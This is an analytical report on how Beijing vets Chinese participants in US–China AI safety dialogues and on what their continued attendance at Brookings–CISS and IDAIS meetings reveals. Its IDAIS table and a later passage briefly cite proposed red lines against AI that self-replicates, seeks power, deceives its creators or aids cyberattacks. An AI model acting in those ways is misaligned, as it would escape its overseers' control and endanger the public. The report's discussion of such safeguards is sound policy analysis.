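Chinese officials regard foreign nonprofits as a security issue first and a matter of civil society second, according to ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law*. Their idea of security starts with the political system. A heading in the State Council's white paper *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025) ("China's national security in the new era") calls for putting political security first, which means protecting the Communist Party's leadership and the socialist system. Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) explains that an article by Chen, China's spy chief, treats these as exposed to AI-generated propaganda. In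 April 2026 Chen also wrote about threats to China for the party's leading theory journal. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists six, beginning with foreign-backed subversion and ending with espionage and the technology contest.

Officials fear that a hostile power could bring down the government without a war by paying sympathetic groups and encouraging discontent. They call this a "colour revolution", after uprisings in Georgia and Ukraine that they blame partly on Western-funded organisations. An official who reasons this way will want to know about foreign money before anyone spends it, but can still value foreign expertise. The overseas nonprofit law provides for protecting groups that follow it and rewarding outstanding contributions to public welfare.

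At least one official warning links foreign nonprofits directly to containment. *重案公布！伸向新疆的"黑手"* ("Major case revealed! The 'black hand' reaching into Xinjiang"), posted by the Institute of Metal Research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes an unnamed foreign nonprofit that hired a consulting firm in Shenzhen. According to the text, the nonprofit kept pressing the firm for evidence of forced labour in Xinjiang and served a Western plan to use the region to contain China. A government scientist who read this might wonder why a foreign nonprofit was interested in Chinese AI. But the charge depended on sanctions over Xinjiang, and the text didn't extend it to scientific meetings.

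American officials give their own academics similar advice. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Safeguarding Academia* (August 2025) lists unsolicited foreign grants and offers of paid engagements at international conferences as warning signs. If a Chinese nonprofit offered to pay an American AI researcher to attend a meeting in Shanghai, a cautious university might well report it. The agency's longer bulletin calls China the broadest and most persistent espionage threat and names several convicted academics, including the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber.

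The two governments differ more in their methods than in how suspicious they are. The American documents mostly advise universities to protect their research and disclose foreign funding, while Chinese law requires a foreign nonprofit's partner to inform the police before a meeting. American officials have worried mainly about stolen technology, while Chinese officials have also worried about the survival of their political system. This difference had narrowed by September 2026, when President Trump blamed China for opposition to AI. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had just warned people who publicly further a foreign power's goals to notify the government.

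### From general suspicion to a particular convener

MSS warnings reveal very little about how the ministry regards SAIF or Brookings, because they are addressed to the whole country and describe behaviour to look out for. The ministry would probably publish them even if it thought every AI convener was harmless.

The MSS could also raise objections privately with a Chinese partner, or refuse a foreign organiser entry, without publishing a reason. If the police concluded that a nonprofit had funded political activity or illegally obtained state secrets in the mainland, the Ministry of Public Security could put it on an "unwelcome list" and bar it from working there again.

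General suspicion of foreign-funded meetings makes attending them riskier. A Chinese participant has to consider how an ordinary conversation about model testing would look to an investigator, and the participant's institute has to consider whether it could defend the meeting afterwards. Both have reason to prefer a convener they already know and to avoid questions about unreleased systems.

As these laws are written, a convener's conduct should matter more than its donors' philosophy, and no provision depends on a link to effective altruism. The filing for a temporary activity covers the source of the money and the purpose of the meeting, and the Counter-Espionage Law covers what participants share with each other. A convener that circulates a written agenda early and keeps the discussion to published work gives its Chinese partner at least some evidence to show the police.

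## How does Beijing control who takes part?

Beijing controls attendance mainly through participants' employers. A professor at a public university needs permission from the faculty and the university before going to a meeting abroad, and must file a report afterwards. Since early 2026, researchers at leading AI companies have reportedly needed official approval to travel. This vetting applies in Munich as well as in Shanghai, so a convener can't avoid it by choosing a neutral venue. It probably strongly affects which Chinese experts the convener meets, but an approval is little evidence of what anyone in China thinks of the convener.

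### A professor's trip to Munich

Suppose an American nonprofit invites a computer scientist at a Chinese public university to a three-day AI safety dialogue in Munich and offers to pay. Several universities publish their rules for work trips abroad. None of the rules below comes from Tsinghua, and some come from schools of tourism or business, but they have much in common, probably in part because universities follow the same national rules. The University of Shanghai for Science and Technology (2025), for example, bases its procedure partly on a joint opinion by the foreign ministry, the finance ministry and two Communist Party bodies.

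The steps below combine several universities' rules. A step is "documented" if a university has published the requirement, "reported" if journalists have described it, and "inferred" if it only seems likely.

1. The nonprofit sends a signed invitation on headed paper. A guide for staff of Sun Yat-sen University's tourism school (2024) requires the letter to come from an address in the country the professor will visit, so the nonprofit might need a German partner to send it. (Documented)
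2. The dean and the Party secretary of the professor's school approve the trip. Some schools add an earlier round. Tongji University's *关于实行经管学院“教职工行政经费公派出国（境）”学院OA系统预报工作的通知* (2025), a business school notice on trips paid from administrative funds, requires reviews by a department head, a school leader and a foreign affairs group before the university's own process starts. (Documented)
3. The university posts a notice of the trip on its internal website. At Sun Yat-sen it stays up for five working days, so colleagues can learn of even a discreet dialogue. (Documented)
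4. The university's international office checks the application. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics accepts none until the source of funding is clear, so the professor would have to explain who is paying. (Documented)
5. The professor submits the agenda and, for a conference paper, the acceptance letter. Sun Yat-sen University's *USC 因公临时出国（境）* (2023) requires both from groups attending international conferences. (Documented) Someone may also read the paper or the professor's talking points. (Inferred)
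6. The university issues a permit and helps with an official passport and a visa. At Beihang University, the permit fixes the number of days abroad. (Documented) The practice of holding academics' passports goes back years, according to Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*. (Reported)
7. The university briefs the professor. Sun Yat-sen's guide for students covers "foreign affairs discipline" as well as paperwork. (Documented, for students) A professor who is going to discuss AI and national security probably hears which subjects to avoid. (Inferred)
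8. The professor files a report after returning. Beihang wants one promptly, and South China Normal University (2024) has an online form for it. (Documented) A ministry or security agency may see some of these reports. (Inferred)

Foreign funding doesn't exempt participants from these controls. Sun Yat-sen University's student rules apply whether the student, the inviter or a third party pays. Meeting online doesn't necessarily avoid the controls either, since the university's staff need approval to attend an international conference by video.

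The approval process is slow. Beihang advises applying at least two months ahead and does not grant approval retroactively. South China Normal University requires 60 days for Chinese staff going to foreign countries. A convener that sends invitations four weeks before a meeting will miss some people who wanted to come, and could easily mistake a missed deadline for a political refusal.

Chinese academics may find it harder to get approval to attend a private dialogue than an ordinary conference. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics treats a trip to a conference that has accepted the traveller's paper as standard academic travel, but most other trips outside the annual plan first need a separate internal request. Someone invited to a closed discussion may have no accepted paper, and would have to persuade an administrator that the discussion is worth the time.

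No Chinese participant in the AI dialogues seems to have published a first-hand account of being vetted, and the written rules don't show how strictly universities apply them or how often they refuse permission. Vetting may be routine for a famous professor with a helpful dean.

### How the path differs for other participants

| Participant | Who probably has to agree | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serving official | The official's ministry or agency | Documented for work trips in general, inferred for AI dialogues |
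| Retired official | A former employer, or the institute the person now advises | Inferred |
| Company researcher | The employer, and government agencies if the work is strategically important | Reported |
| Scientist based outside the mainland | No mainland employer | Inferred |

Beijing wrote the joint opinion that universities now apply to professors for serving officials. Officials need permission even for a Track 1.5 meeting. Song and Guan (2026), in an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, advise them to check the rules on approval and passport custody even before private trips. An official's ministry would probably also want to agree on what the official may say, though no published rule on AI dialogues confirms this.

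Retired officials usually take part in dialogues as advisers or professors at an institution, which presumably handles the approvals. They can say more than serving officials but may still have pensions, reputations and former colleagues to consider.

Chinese scientists who work in Singapore or California don't need permission from a mainland dean, so they are much easier to invite at short notice. But working abroad doesn't remove every risk. Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem on Innovation and Security* (2025), an advisory for American research security staff, cites a Japanese woman whom a Chinese court sentenced to six years in prison for activity in Japan more than a decade earlier. Scientists with parents or research partners in China may well be careful for that reason, wherever they live.

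### Travel limits on AI researchers

The tightest reported controls apply to company researchers. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that government agencies had begun requiring approval for foreign travel by people doing advanced AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*. Nusca noted that applying such controls to private AI firms was new. It was unclear whether seniority or the type of work determined who was affected.

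The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* also reported that employers were asking top researchers to surrender their passports, a practice it traced to DeepSeek. The evidence for this is weaker than for the approval requirement. The difference matters little to a convener, because a researcher who needs approval can't promise to attend, whether or not their employer holds their passport.

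By late September, the approval requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Beijing reportedly plans to add more people over time. Restricting family travel makes much more sense as a way to stop executives from leaving for good with valuable knowledge, since it does little to control what they say at conferences.

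A separate regulation on exit and entry took effect on 15 September. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), gave its aims as orderly border administration, travellers' rights and national security. The text, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), contains two provisions that could affect people who attend dialogues:

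- The authorities can bar a citizen from leaving for six months to three years after returning from abroad, if the person engaged in illegal activities there that endangered national security and interests.
- The commerce ministry and other central departments can bar a citizen who has broken rules on export controls or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no time limit for these bans.

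The authorities must give the person written reasons, unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much this changes. Song and Guan stress that the regulation creates no general duty to seek approval before leaving, and that a person's job or employer is not enough to justify a ban. The Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC (2026) reads the same article more broadly, as a clear legal basis for bans where national security is at risk, even if nobody has broken a specific law such as the export control law. The wording about technology requires a violation, which favours Song and Guan, but it also refers to "other regulations" without naming them. According to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, expected that only actual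 cases would show outsiders how China would use its "wide remit".

Beijing could already stop people from leaving China before the new regulation. Months before it took effect, the authorities reportedly barred the co-founders of Manus, a Singapore-based AI company founded in China, from leaving the country while the government opposed the company's sale to Meta. That dispute was about a $2 billion acquisition, so it doesn't show how officials would treat a safety workshop.

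Conversation can carry a legal risk for engineers. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether "oral communications" could amount to a transfer of controlled technology. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, also describes outbound investment rules, in force since July 2026, that restrict sending technical staff across borders in some circumstances. The investment rules probably don't cover a three-day dialogue, but a cautious company lawyer could still advise an engineer not to go.

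### Authorised Chinese counterparts

Many conveners work with a Chinese institution that can manage vetting for them. China doesn't appear to publish a list of bodies authorised to hold AI dialogues, so outsiders have to infer an institution's authority from its record of hosting foreigners openly and repeatedly, as CISS has done with Brookings.

A Chinese counterpart such as Tsinghua can choose the Chinese team, send invitations that university administrators recognise, and judge which topics will cause trouble. It also takes on some of the blame if something goes wrong. Under the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology's travel rules, for example, both whoever sends someone abroad and whoever approves the trip are responsible. A dean who has never heard of SAIF can approve a trip more comfortably if Tsinghua has organised it.

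The Chinese counterpart may not be independent of the Party. According to the Hoover Institution, Party committees at several leading universities, including Tsinghua, absorbed the presidents' offices in 2024. The offices kept their separate names, partly to make exchanges with foreigners easier. Hoover is warning American universities about risk, and its account may underrate how much freedom individual professors have in practice. It acknowledges that the Chinese government "genuinely welcomes international research collaboration", but on Beijing's terms and under its supervision.

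The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) is closer to the government than a university centre is. Zhou Enlai, then both premier and foreign minister, started it in 1949 to build contacts with foreigners outside formal diplomacy. It works under the foreign ministry's guidance, and its president, Wang Chao, is a former vice-minister there. When CPIFA holds an unofficial meeting, the ministry can therefore follow it closely without having to defend what anyone said.

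CPIFA runs the China–US AI Track Two Dialogue, which held its third meeting by video on 28 February 2025. Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) names eight people on the Chinese side:

| Background | Participants |
|---|---|
| Former senior officials | Wang Chao; Cui Tiankai, former ambassador to the United States; Jiang Xiaojuan, former deputy secretary-general of the State Council and now a professor |
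| Scholars and scientists | Xue Lan of Tsinghua; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; Hu Guoping of the University of Science and Technology of China |
| Company executives | Liang Zhixiang of Baidu; Mei Tao, founder of HiDream.ai |

Craig Mundie, a former chief research and strategy officer at Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, led the American side. The announcement describes the other Americans only as a rotating group with experience in government and business, and names no American host or donor. The two sides discussed current risks in AI governance and possible recommendations, and said they were willing to keep talking.

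The team was senior and had a good mix of skills, and some members could probably get a message to ministers. But an institute close to the foreign ministry had assembled it. An American who wanted to hear from a junior safety engineer at DeepSeek, or from a scholar who thinks Chinese policy is wrong, would have had to look elsewhere.

### What is the vetting for?

Much of this control is ordinary administration. A tourism scholar going to a hotel management conference fills in the same forms as a computer scientist going to discuss loss of control over AI. Tongji's business school introduced its extra review to carry out the Party's campaign against official extravagance. Beihang bans sightseeing trips and expects travellers to choose Chinese airlines where possible. Rules like these suggest that administrators worry at least as much about wasted public money as about foreign ideas. The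 University of Shanghai for Science and Technology lists wider participation in international academic exchange among the aims of its rules.

But institutions can use the same process to control what people say. They can influence a participant through the Party secretary's signature, the agenda in the file and the report afterwards. None of the published university rules above requires approval of a speaker's words, but an experienced professor may know the limits without such a rule. For company researchers, the reported purpose of the controls is to keep technical knowledge in China. This is narrower than policing opinion, but it still affects a safety dialogue, because knowing how a laboratory tests its models is valuable to competitors too.

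Vetting might also help a dialogue's results reach decision-makers, because someone senior has approved the trip, someone expects a report, and a counterpart such as CPIFA can pass that report to the foreign ministry. Governments seem to find unofficial talks useful at important moments. Orange Wang reported in *Unofficial exchanges soared ahead of Xi-Biden meeting to smooth path for talks* that such talks surged before Presidents Xi and Biden met in November 2023. A convener that wants to influence policy might therefore prefer a well-connected delegation to one that speaks more freely.

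But it is unclear how widely the reports are shared. The university rules only require sending them to a university office, and a report that does reach the foreign ministry may not reach an agency that can act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists more than half a dozen Chinese bodies with a stake in AI risk, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the armed forces, but finds none with clear power to evaluate the most advanced models. It describes a similar gap in Washington, where the people who understand the models are often not the people with authority.

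The balance between these purposes probably varies with the participant. Routine administration explains most of what a professor goes through, and protecting technology explains most of the limits on company researchers. Access to decision-makers best explains the makeup of a team like CPIFA's, since routine administration is unlikely to account for who was chosen.

### How vetting affects who is heard

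Conveners hear from a filtered group even if nobody tells the participants what to say. Suppose a convener invites 10 policy scholars and 10 engineers from leading companies. Six of the engineers and two of the scholars think loss of control is the most urgent danger, which is 40% of those invited. Eight scholars and two engineers then get permission to travel. If permission doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, the expected share among those who can travel is 28%. The convener could then underestimate Chinese experts' concern about loss of control because engineers find it harder to travel.

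The figures are invented, and the bias could go the other way if scholars worried more than engineers. Permission may also depend on a person's opinions, which would make the distortion worse. A dean might prefer to send someone reliable, and a scholar with unusual views might not bother to apply. The convener rarely learns why someone didn't come, because a person who couldn't get approval can say they were busy.

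Vetting can also change what approved participants say. A professor who has to write a report may repeat the official position in the formal session and be franker over dinner. Repeated meetings are valuable because the same people can gradually work out what they can discuss. Since participants may hold back, conveners should be careful about describing the views they hear as what "Chinese experts" think. Inviting scientists based abroad fills some of the gaps, but they may know little about current work in Chinese laboratories.

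### American filters

The US government and American politics also limit who attends. A 2020 presidential proclamation barred study and research visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military technology programme. Short conference visits require different visas, but a scientist from one of those institutions might reasonably decide that applying wasn't worth the trouble. This is one practical reason to meet in a third country.

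Political pressure affects the American side as well. Wang Jisi, a leading scholar of US–China relations at Peking University, visited the United States in 2023 and noticed that people talked about stabilizing relations but never about improving them. Someone at a think tank told him, according to Orange Wang's report, that doing so might bring criticism or even attacks. This is a second-hand remark from one person, but it suggests that some Americans also censor themselves or stay away.

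Fear of detention may keep some Americans from attending meetings in China. In June 2026 the Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, a US citizen and political analyst, in Yunnan province. The US government considers the detention improper, while Beijing says he is suspected of breaking Chinese law. The case had no apparent connection with AI, but a policy researcher might still consider it before accepting an invitation to Shanghai.

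### What an approval means

A university that approves a trip to a SAIF or Brookings meeting has decided that one employee may attend one event. The office handling the request has probably seen the convener's name on the invitation and may know who is paying. The dean may have looked only at the dates and budget, and may never have heard of the convener or its donors. At most, approval suggests that nobody involved objected strongly enough to stop the trip.

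The same caution applies to refusals. A university can turn down a trip because the application was late, the travel budget was spent or the professor had classes to teach. If several institutions suddenly withdrew from one convener's meetings but kept sending people to similar ones, that would be much stronger evidence of an objection to the convener.

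## What does China's continued participation show?

Chinese institutions have kept attending the main AI dialogues since 2019, through bad periods in US–China relations and two changes of US president. Their attendance is good evidence that they find the meetings useful, but not that they think the hosts are independent, because they would have much the same reasons to attend either way. They may come to learn from foreigners and to influence them. That explanation fits the record best, but it is also the hardest to prove wrong.

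### Fourteen rounds with Brookings

CISS and Brookings have met 14 times since October 2019, according to the collection CISS published in June 2026. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, and John Allen, the retired general who was then president of Brookings, started the project. Xiao and Zhu (2024) recall in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the teams kept up two dialogues a year even when relations between the two countries were at their worst.

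The American count matches this. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, said at a January 2025 event that there had been 11 rounds and that the next would be in Munich, according to Brookings' transcript, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Two rounds a year from October 2019 would have produced 11 by the end of 2024. Three more followed in the next 13 months.

The early rounds dealt mostly with AI-enabled weapons. The teams lacked real cases to study, so they worked through hypothetical ones, such as those involving autonomous weapons, intelligent systems in space or the deep ocean, and a large model advising commanders in battle. They also set up a working group on terminology. By 2024 it had reached what Xiao and Zhu call consensus on 25 terms, although the two sides still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence.

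"Consensus" may suggest more agreement than there was. Brookings says the two teams wrote parallel glossaries, one each, to show each other precisely what they meant by a word. Each side has now published three reports on terminology.

The discussions have since widened. According to CISS, the February 2026 round covered the meaning of "loss of control", ways of ranking AI risks, and misuse by non-state actors. Dong Ting, who has taken part for CISS, writes in the June collection that US–China discussions of AI safety have spread from military AI to frontier models, biosecurity and cybersecurity, but have hardly touched on disinformation. She explains that disinformation usually comes up internationally as an accusation. Terrorist use of pathogens is easier to discuss because neither government has to defend it.

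### Five meetings of IDAIS

IDAIS has met five times, twice in China. The table gives the number of signatories based in mainland China, including Fu Ying, who is listed without an institution.

| Meeting | Dates | Chinese host | Mainland signatories | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | October 2023 | None | 4 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
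| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | None named | 13 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power or deceives its creators |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | None | 12 | Emergency agreements between states, and safety guarantees for advanced systems |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 15 | Safety checks by developers, and red lines that outsiders can verify |
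| London | 17–19 April 2026 | None | At least 2 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

The signatory data for the first three meetings come from IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Shanghai figure is less certain because it comes from an unofficial copy of the organisers' website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The date of the first meeting is also slightly uncertain. The organisers give 31 October, but *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, gives 18–20 October. The later date may be when the organisers released the statement.

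Signatures are an imperfect guide to who attended a meeting. The Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes his July 2025 visit to China as apparently his first. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but isn't listed as a signatory.

Both meetings in China gave the foreign scientists access to Chinese officials. In Beijing they presented their red lines to senior officials, who, according to the organisers, "expressed enthusiasm". The Shanghai group also met officials and technology executives. Around the same time, Hinton, Andrew Yao and two Americans, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member. The published summary doesn't list the safety risks they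 discussed.

The London statement went further into practical defence than the earlier ones. It warned that people with very limited resources could gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The version published by Tsinghua AIR recommends that the leading AI countries each build their own capacity to test models, exchange warnings about cyber threats, and require DNA manufacturers to screen orders. It says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. Chinese participants may find such a text easier to sign because it asks both governments to act.

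### Has China ever pulled back?

Neither series shows a clear Chinese refusal or a long pause. Xiao and Zhu admit that academic discussion with Brookings "progressed haltingly" as trust declined, but describe no break in the meetings. The Brookings rounds also continued during the two-year gap in official AI talks after Geneva.

IDAIS has become less frequent. The first three meetings were five or six months apart, and the next two gaps were about ten and nine months. SAIF was separating from FAR.AI during the first long gap and had only a small staff. These are simpler explanations than Chinese hesitation, though that is also possible.

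Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang HongJiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the first three statements but are not on the Shanghai list. Nobody else from the Beijing Academy is on it. Neither man has publicly explained his absence, though the hosts in Shanghai seem to have drawn on their own researchers.

Company representation varied more. Four company founders or executives from the mainland, including people from Zhipu AI and ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Two signed in Shanghai, one in Venice and none in Oxford. The difficulty of travelling abroad may explain this pattern, but the Venice meeting came well before the travel curbs reported in 2026, and SAIF may have invited more company people when it met near their offices.

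### "Mutual interest", according to Brookings

In a Brookings podcast published on 1 July 2026, Ryan Hass and David Edelman gave the fullest American explanation of why the talks continue. They recorded it at a UN conference in Geneva, where Edelman had just appeared on stage with Xiao Qian. Edelman said the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Each government fears that AI could help a terrorist or turn a misunderstanding into a war, so each has a reason to keep talking to its rival.

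Edelman also stressed that unofficial talks are deniable. He added that officials seldom have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study, but can take up whatever seems useful. Hass described progress as "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before a sudden improvement.

If they are right, China could send a team to Brookings for years without trusting it. Deniability makes it less risky to attend talks with a host one doubts, because a bad idea commits nobody. But Edelman was talking about trust between governments, and he didn't claim to know what CISS thinks of Brookings or its donors. The two teams may trust each other much more after seven years.

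Hass and Edelman were describing their own project, so they have an interest in presenting it as worthwhile. They also have to defend it in Washington, where an American who claimed to trust Chinese counterparts would invite ridicule. "Mutual interest" is a safe answer for both purposes. But Xiao gives a similar account from the Chinese side, writing in the June collection that many traditional channels for building trust have clearly weakened and that AI safety is one of the few fields where constructive contact remains possible.

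### What three explanations predict

Chinese institutions may attend because they think the convener is independent, because they value access to Washington, or because they want to learn and exert influence. These explanations are worth testing, and each leads to somewhat different expectations.

| Reason for attending | Conveners chosen | People who attend | When relations worsen | When the White House changes party |
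|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the convener's independence | Bodies with few ties to any government | Scholars and scientists, with little official involvement | Attendance holds | No change |
| Access to Washington | American bodies with well-connected staff | Former diplomats and specialists on the United States | Attendance holds or rises as official channels close | A shift to conveners close to the new government |
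| Learning and influence | Any body with expertise or an audience | People who can use what they hear or report it to officials | Attendance holds while the meetings remain useful | Little change |

All three explanations are consistent with continued attendance when relations are poor, so the continuity that conveners often cite doesn't help distinguish between them. The choice of partners and participants is more informative.

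### Which conveners does China accept?

Chinese institutions do not seem to insist that their partners be detached from government, since they work with Brookings. A retired general helped to found the dialogue, Kahl had been a senior Pentagon official, and Hass and Edelman both served in government. The Ditchley Foundation, which hosted the first IDAIS, is a similar case. CHAI's press release for the meeting, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, described the foundation as working towards "the renewal of democratic societies, states and alliances". Four scientists based in mainland China signed the resulting statement.

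Chinese participants also do not avoid people whose employers oppose Chinese interests. The 12 people from the mainland signed the Venice statement alongside Sam Bowman of Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter chip controls.

But a Chinese scholar may reasonably think Brookings is independent in the limited sense that it takes no orders from President Trump, even though its staff know many officials and may work for a future government. The choice of Brookings is compatible with a belief in that kind of independence.

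A desire for access to Washington explains the choice of Brookings well, but it doesn't explain why CISS held four rounds of China–Europe talks with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. Xiao and Zhu also mention dialogues with think tanks in Southeast Asia. An institute that wanted only access to Washington would be unlikely to hold all these talks. It might hope that some European ideas would reach Washington, but talking to Americans directly would be quicker.

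IDAIS doesn't fit the access explanation well either. In Beijing and Shanghai, foreigners got access to Chinese officials, while an Oxford University institute co-hosted the London meeting. Chinese scholars also have other ways to reach American politicians. Eleven days after the London meeting, Xue Lan of Tsinghua spoke on Capitol Hill at a public event that Senator Bernie Sanders convened, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

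Chinese bodies work with many other American nonprofits. In October 2025 the China–US Green Fund and an American nonprofit held their eighth dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing. Semiconductors were among the subjects, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The next month the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington held a biosecurity dialogue that led to a joint statement with a Chinese arms control association. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment joined CISS, Concordia AI and others in hosting a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crises involving advanced AI.

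This range suggests a general willingness to meet American experts. If Beijing admits almost every respectable American nonprofit with a suitable partner, we can infer little about any one of them, including SAIF, from its admission.

### Who comes, and what do they take home?

The third explanation best fits the Chinese participants. Brookings and CISS both invited official observers, sent summary reports to government departments and kept their governments informed. CISS also does commissioned research for Chinese ministries, including those for foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. A scholar at such an institute has several ways to tell officials what an American said about testing AI weapons.

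CISS's writers say one aim of the dialogues is to influence policy. Sun Chenghao hopes Track II will build up policy ideas and expert consensus for official talks. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in the same collection that the dialogues have already had real effects on policy, though he doesn't list them. He wants their results to reach the people who make military decisions, which suggests they often don't.

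IDAIS has also attracted people who can use its ideas at home. The Shanghai signatories apparently included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state institute that evaluates AI systems and advises on policy. CAICT collects safety commitments from Chinese companies. Days after the Shanghai meeting, an updated set added a promise to take an active part in global dialogues on AI safety. IDAIS is one such dialogue, although the promise doesn't name it.

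Technical ideas may have spread too. The Beijing statement proposed red lines on self-replication, deception and cyberattacks in March 2024. That July, Zhou Bowen suggested warning lines and red lines for AI, and in 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework that covers all three dangers. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement. The ideas may have come from IDAIS, but they were circulating widely elsewhere, and people who already believed in red lines were the most likely to attend.

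Taking part abroad may also have helped Chinese scientists be heard at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association to a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s, and counts Chinese participation in meetings such as the Bletchley summit as part of that history. The association is a coalition that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. In July 2025, an official of China's main economic planning agency publicly confirmed that it had government support.

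The access explanation still fits diplomats well. In February 2025, CPIFA, the institute close to the foreign ministry, assembled a team that included a former ambassador to Washington. Such diplomats can interpret American politics and perhaps reach old contacts. But a computer scientist at IDAIS probably has other motives, including a sincere fear of what AI might do.

The choice of participants is also imperfect evidence of Beijing's preferences because the convener helps choose them. SAIF invites scientists, so scientists attend even though Beijing may have preferred other participants.

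### What happened when the White House changed hands?

The change of American president in January 2025 is a better test of the access explanation. Zhou Wenxing, the Nanjing University scholar, had classed Brookings as close to the Democratic Party and advised Chinese institutes to talk to conservative think tanks as well. If CISS had wanted only access to the current president, it might then have neglected Brookings. Instead, it held three more rounds of dialogue with Brookings in a little over a year.

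That counts against a narrow version of the explanation. A broader version could still be true, because American governments change and today's Brookings scholar may be a deputy secretary in a few years. CISS may also have cultivated conservative contacts in private while keeping an old partner. The public record of the Brookings dialogue wouldn't show this.

IDAIS is a rough test of whether a change of organiser matters to participants. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed its statements before and after SAIF separated from FAR.AI. But the two organisations shared some staff and donors, so a participant who objected to one would probably have objected to the other.

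### Why does a long record add so little?

Fourteen rounds look like strong evidence of confidence in Brookings. Suppose, though, that CISS would attend a given round with a probability of 90% if it thought Brookings independent, and 80% if it didn't, because the talks would be useful anyway. An observer who began with even odds that CISS thinks Brookings independent should move only to about 53% after seeing it attend:

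0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

It would be a mistake to treat the 14 rounds as 14 separate tests, which would raise the figure to about 84%. If CISS would attend one round just because it is useful, it would probably attend the next for the same reason, so the later rounds mostly repeat the evidence of the first. The probabilities are invented, but the same problem arises whenever an institute has good reasons to attend a meeting run by people it doubts.

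The same reasoning calls for caution about the third explanation. A desire to learn and exert influence could explain attendance at nearly any meeting, with nearly any host, so its fit with the record is weak evidence. The reports to ministries and the presence of state evaluators do support it somewhat, because a belief in the convener's independence would give no reason to expect either.

It would be more informative if CISS had turned down one American nonprofit and accepted a similar invitation from another with different donors, but no such case is known.

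### Precedents from nuclear arms control

Noema likens IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries have discussed nuclear weapons since 1957. China's participation in Pugwash was much less steady. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first conference, and Chinese scientists took part until 1960, then stayed away until 1985.

Politics alone can explain Chinese scientists' absence from Pugwash. China was falling out with the Soviet Union, whose scientists had a large role in the conferences, and was working on the nuclear bomb that it tested in 1964. The Cultural Revolution then cut most Chinese scientists off from foreign colleagues. Chinese scientists needed the state's approval to attend, so their absence is evidence of what the government wanted, but only weak evidence of what individual physicists thought of the conferences.

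Zhou attended the first Pugwash conference even though a rich capitalist, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, paid for it. It is unclear whether anyone in Beijing later objected to Pugwash's donors.

The US National Academy of Sciences, a private institution that advises the American government, has a steadier record. Its committee on arms control began regular talks with a group of Chinese scientists in the late 1980s. The group belonged to a Chinese association for peace and disarmament and drew on experts from the country's nuclear weapons programme, so its members were working under official supervision. American foundations helped support the committee. In 2008 the two sides published a joint glossary of nuclear security terms, as the Brookings and CISS teams later did for AI.

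The clearest interruption in nuclear contacts of this kind began in Washington in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons designs through espionage. A separate exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories then ended. It is unclear whether the source of the academy's money ever worried the Chinese side, or who covered the Chinese scientists' costs.

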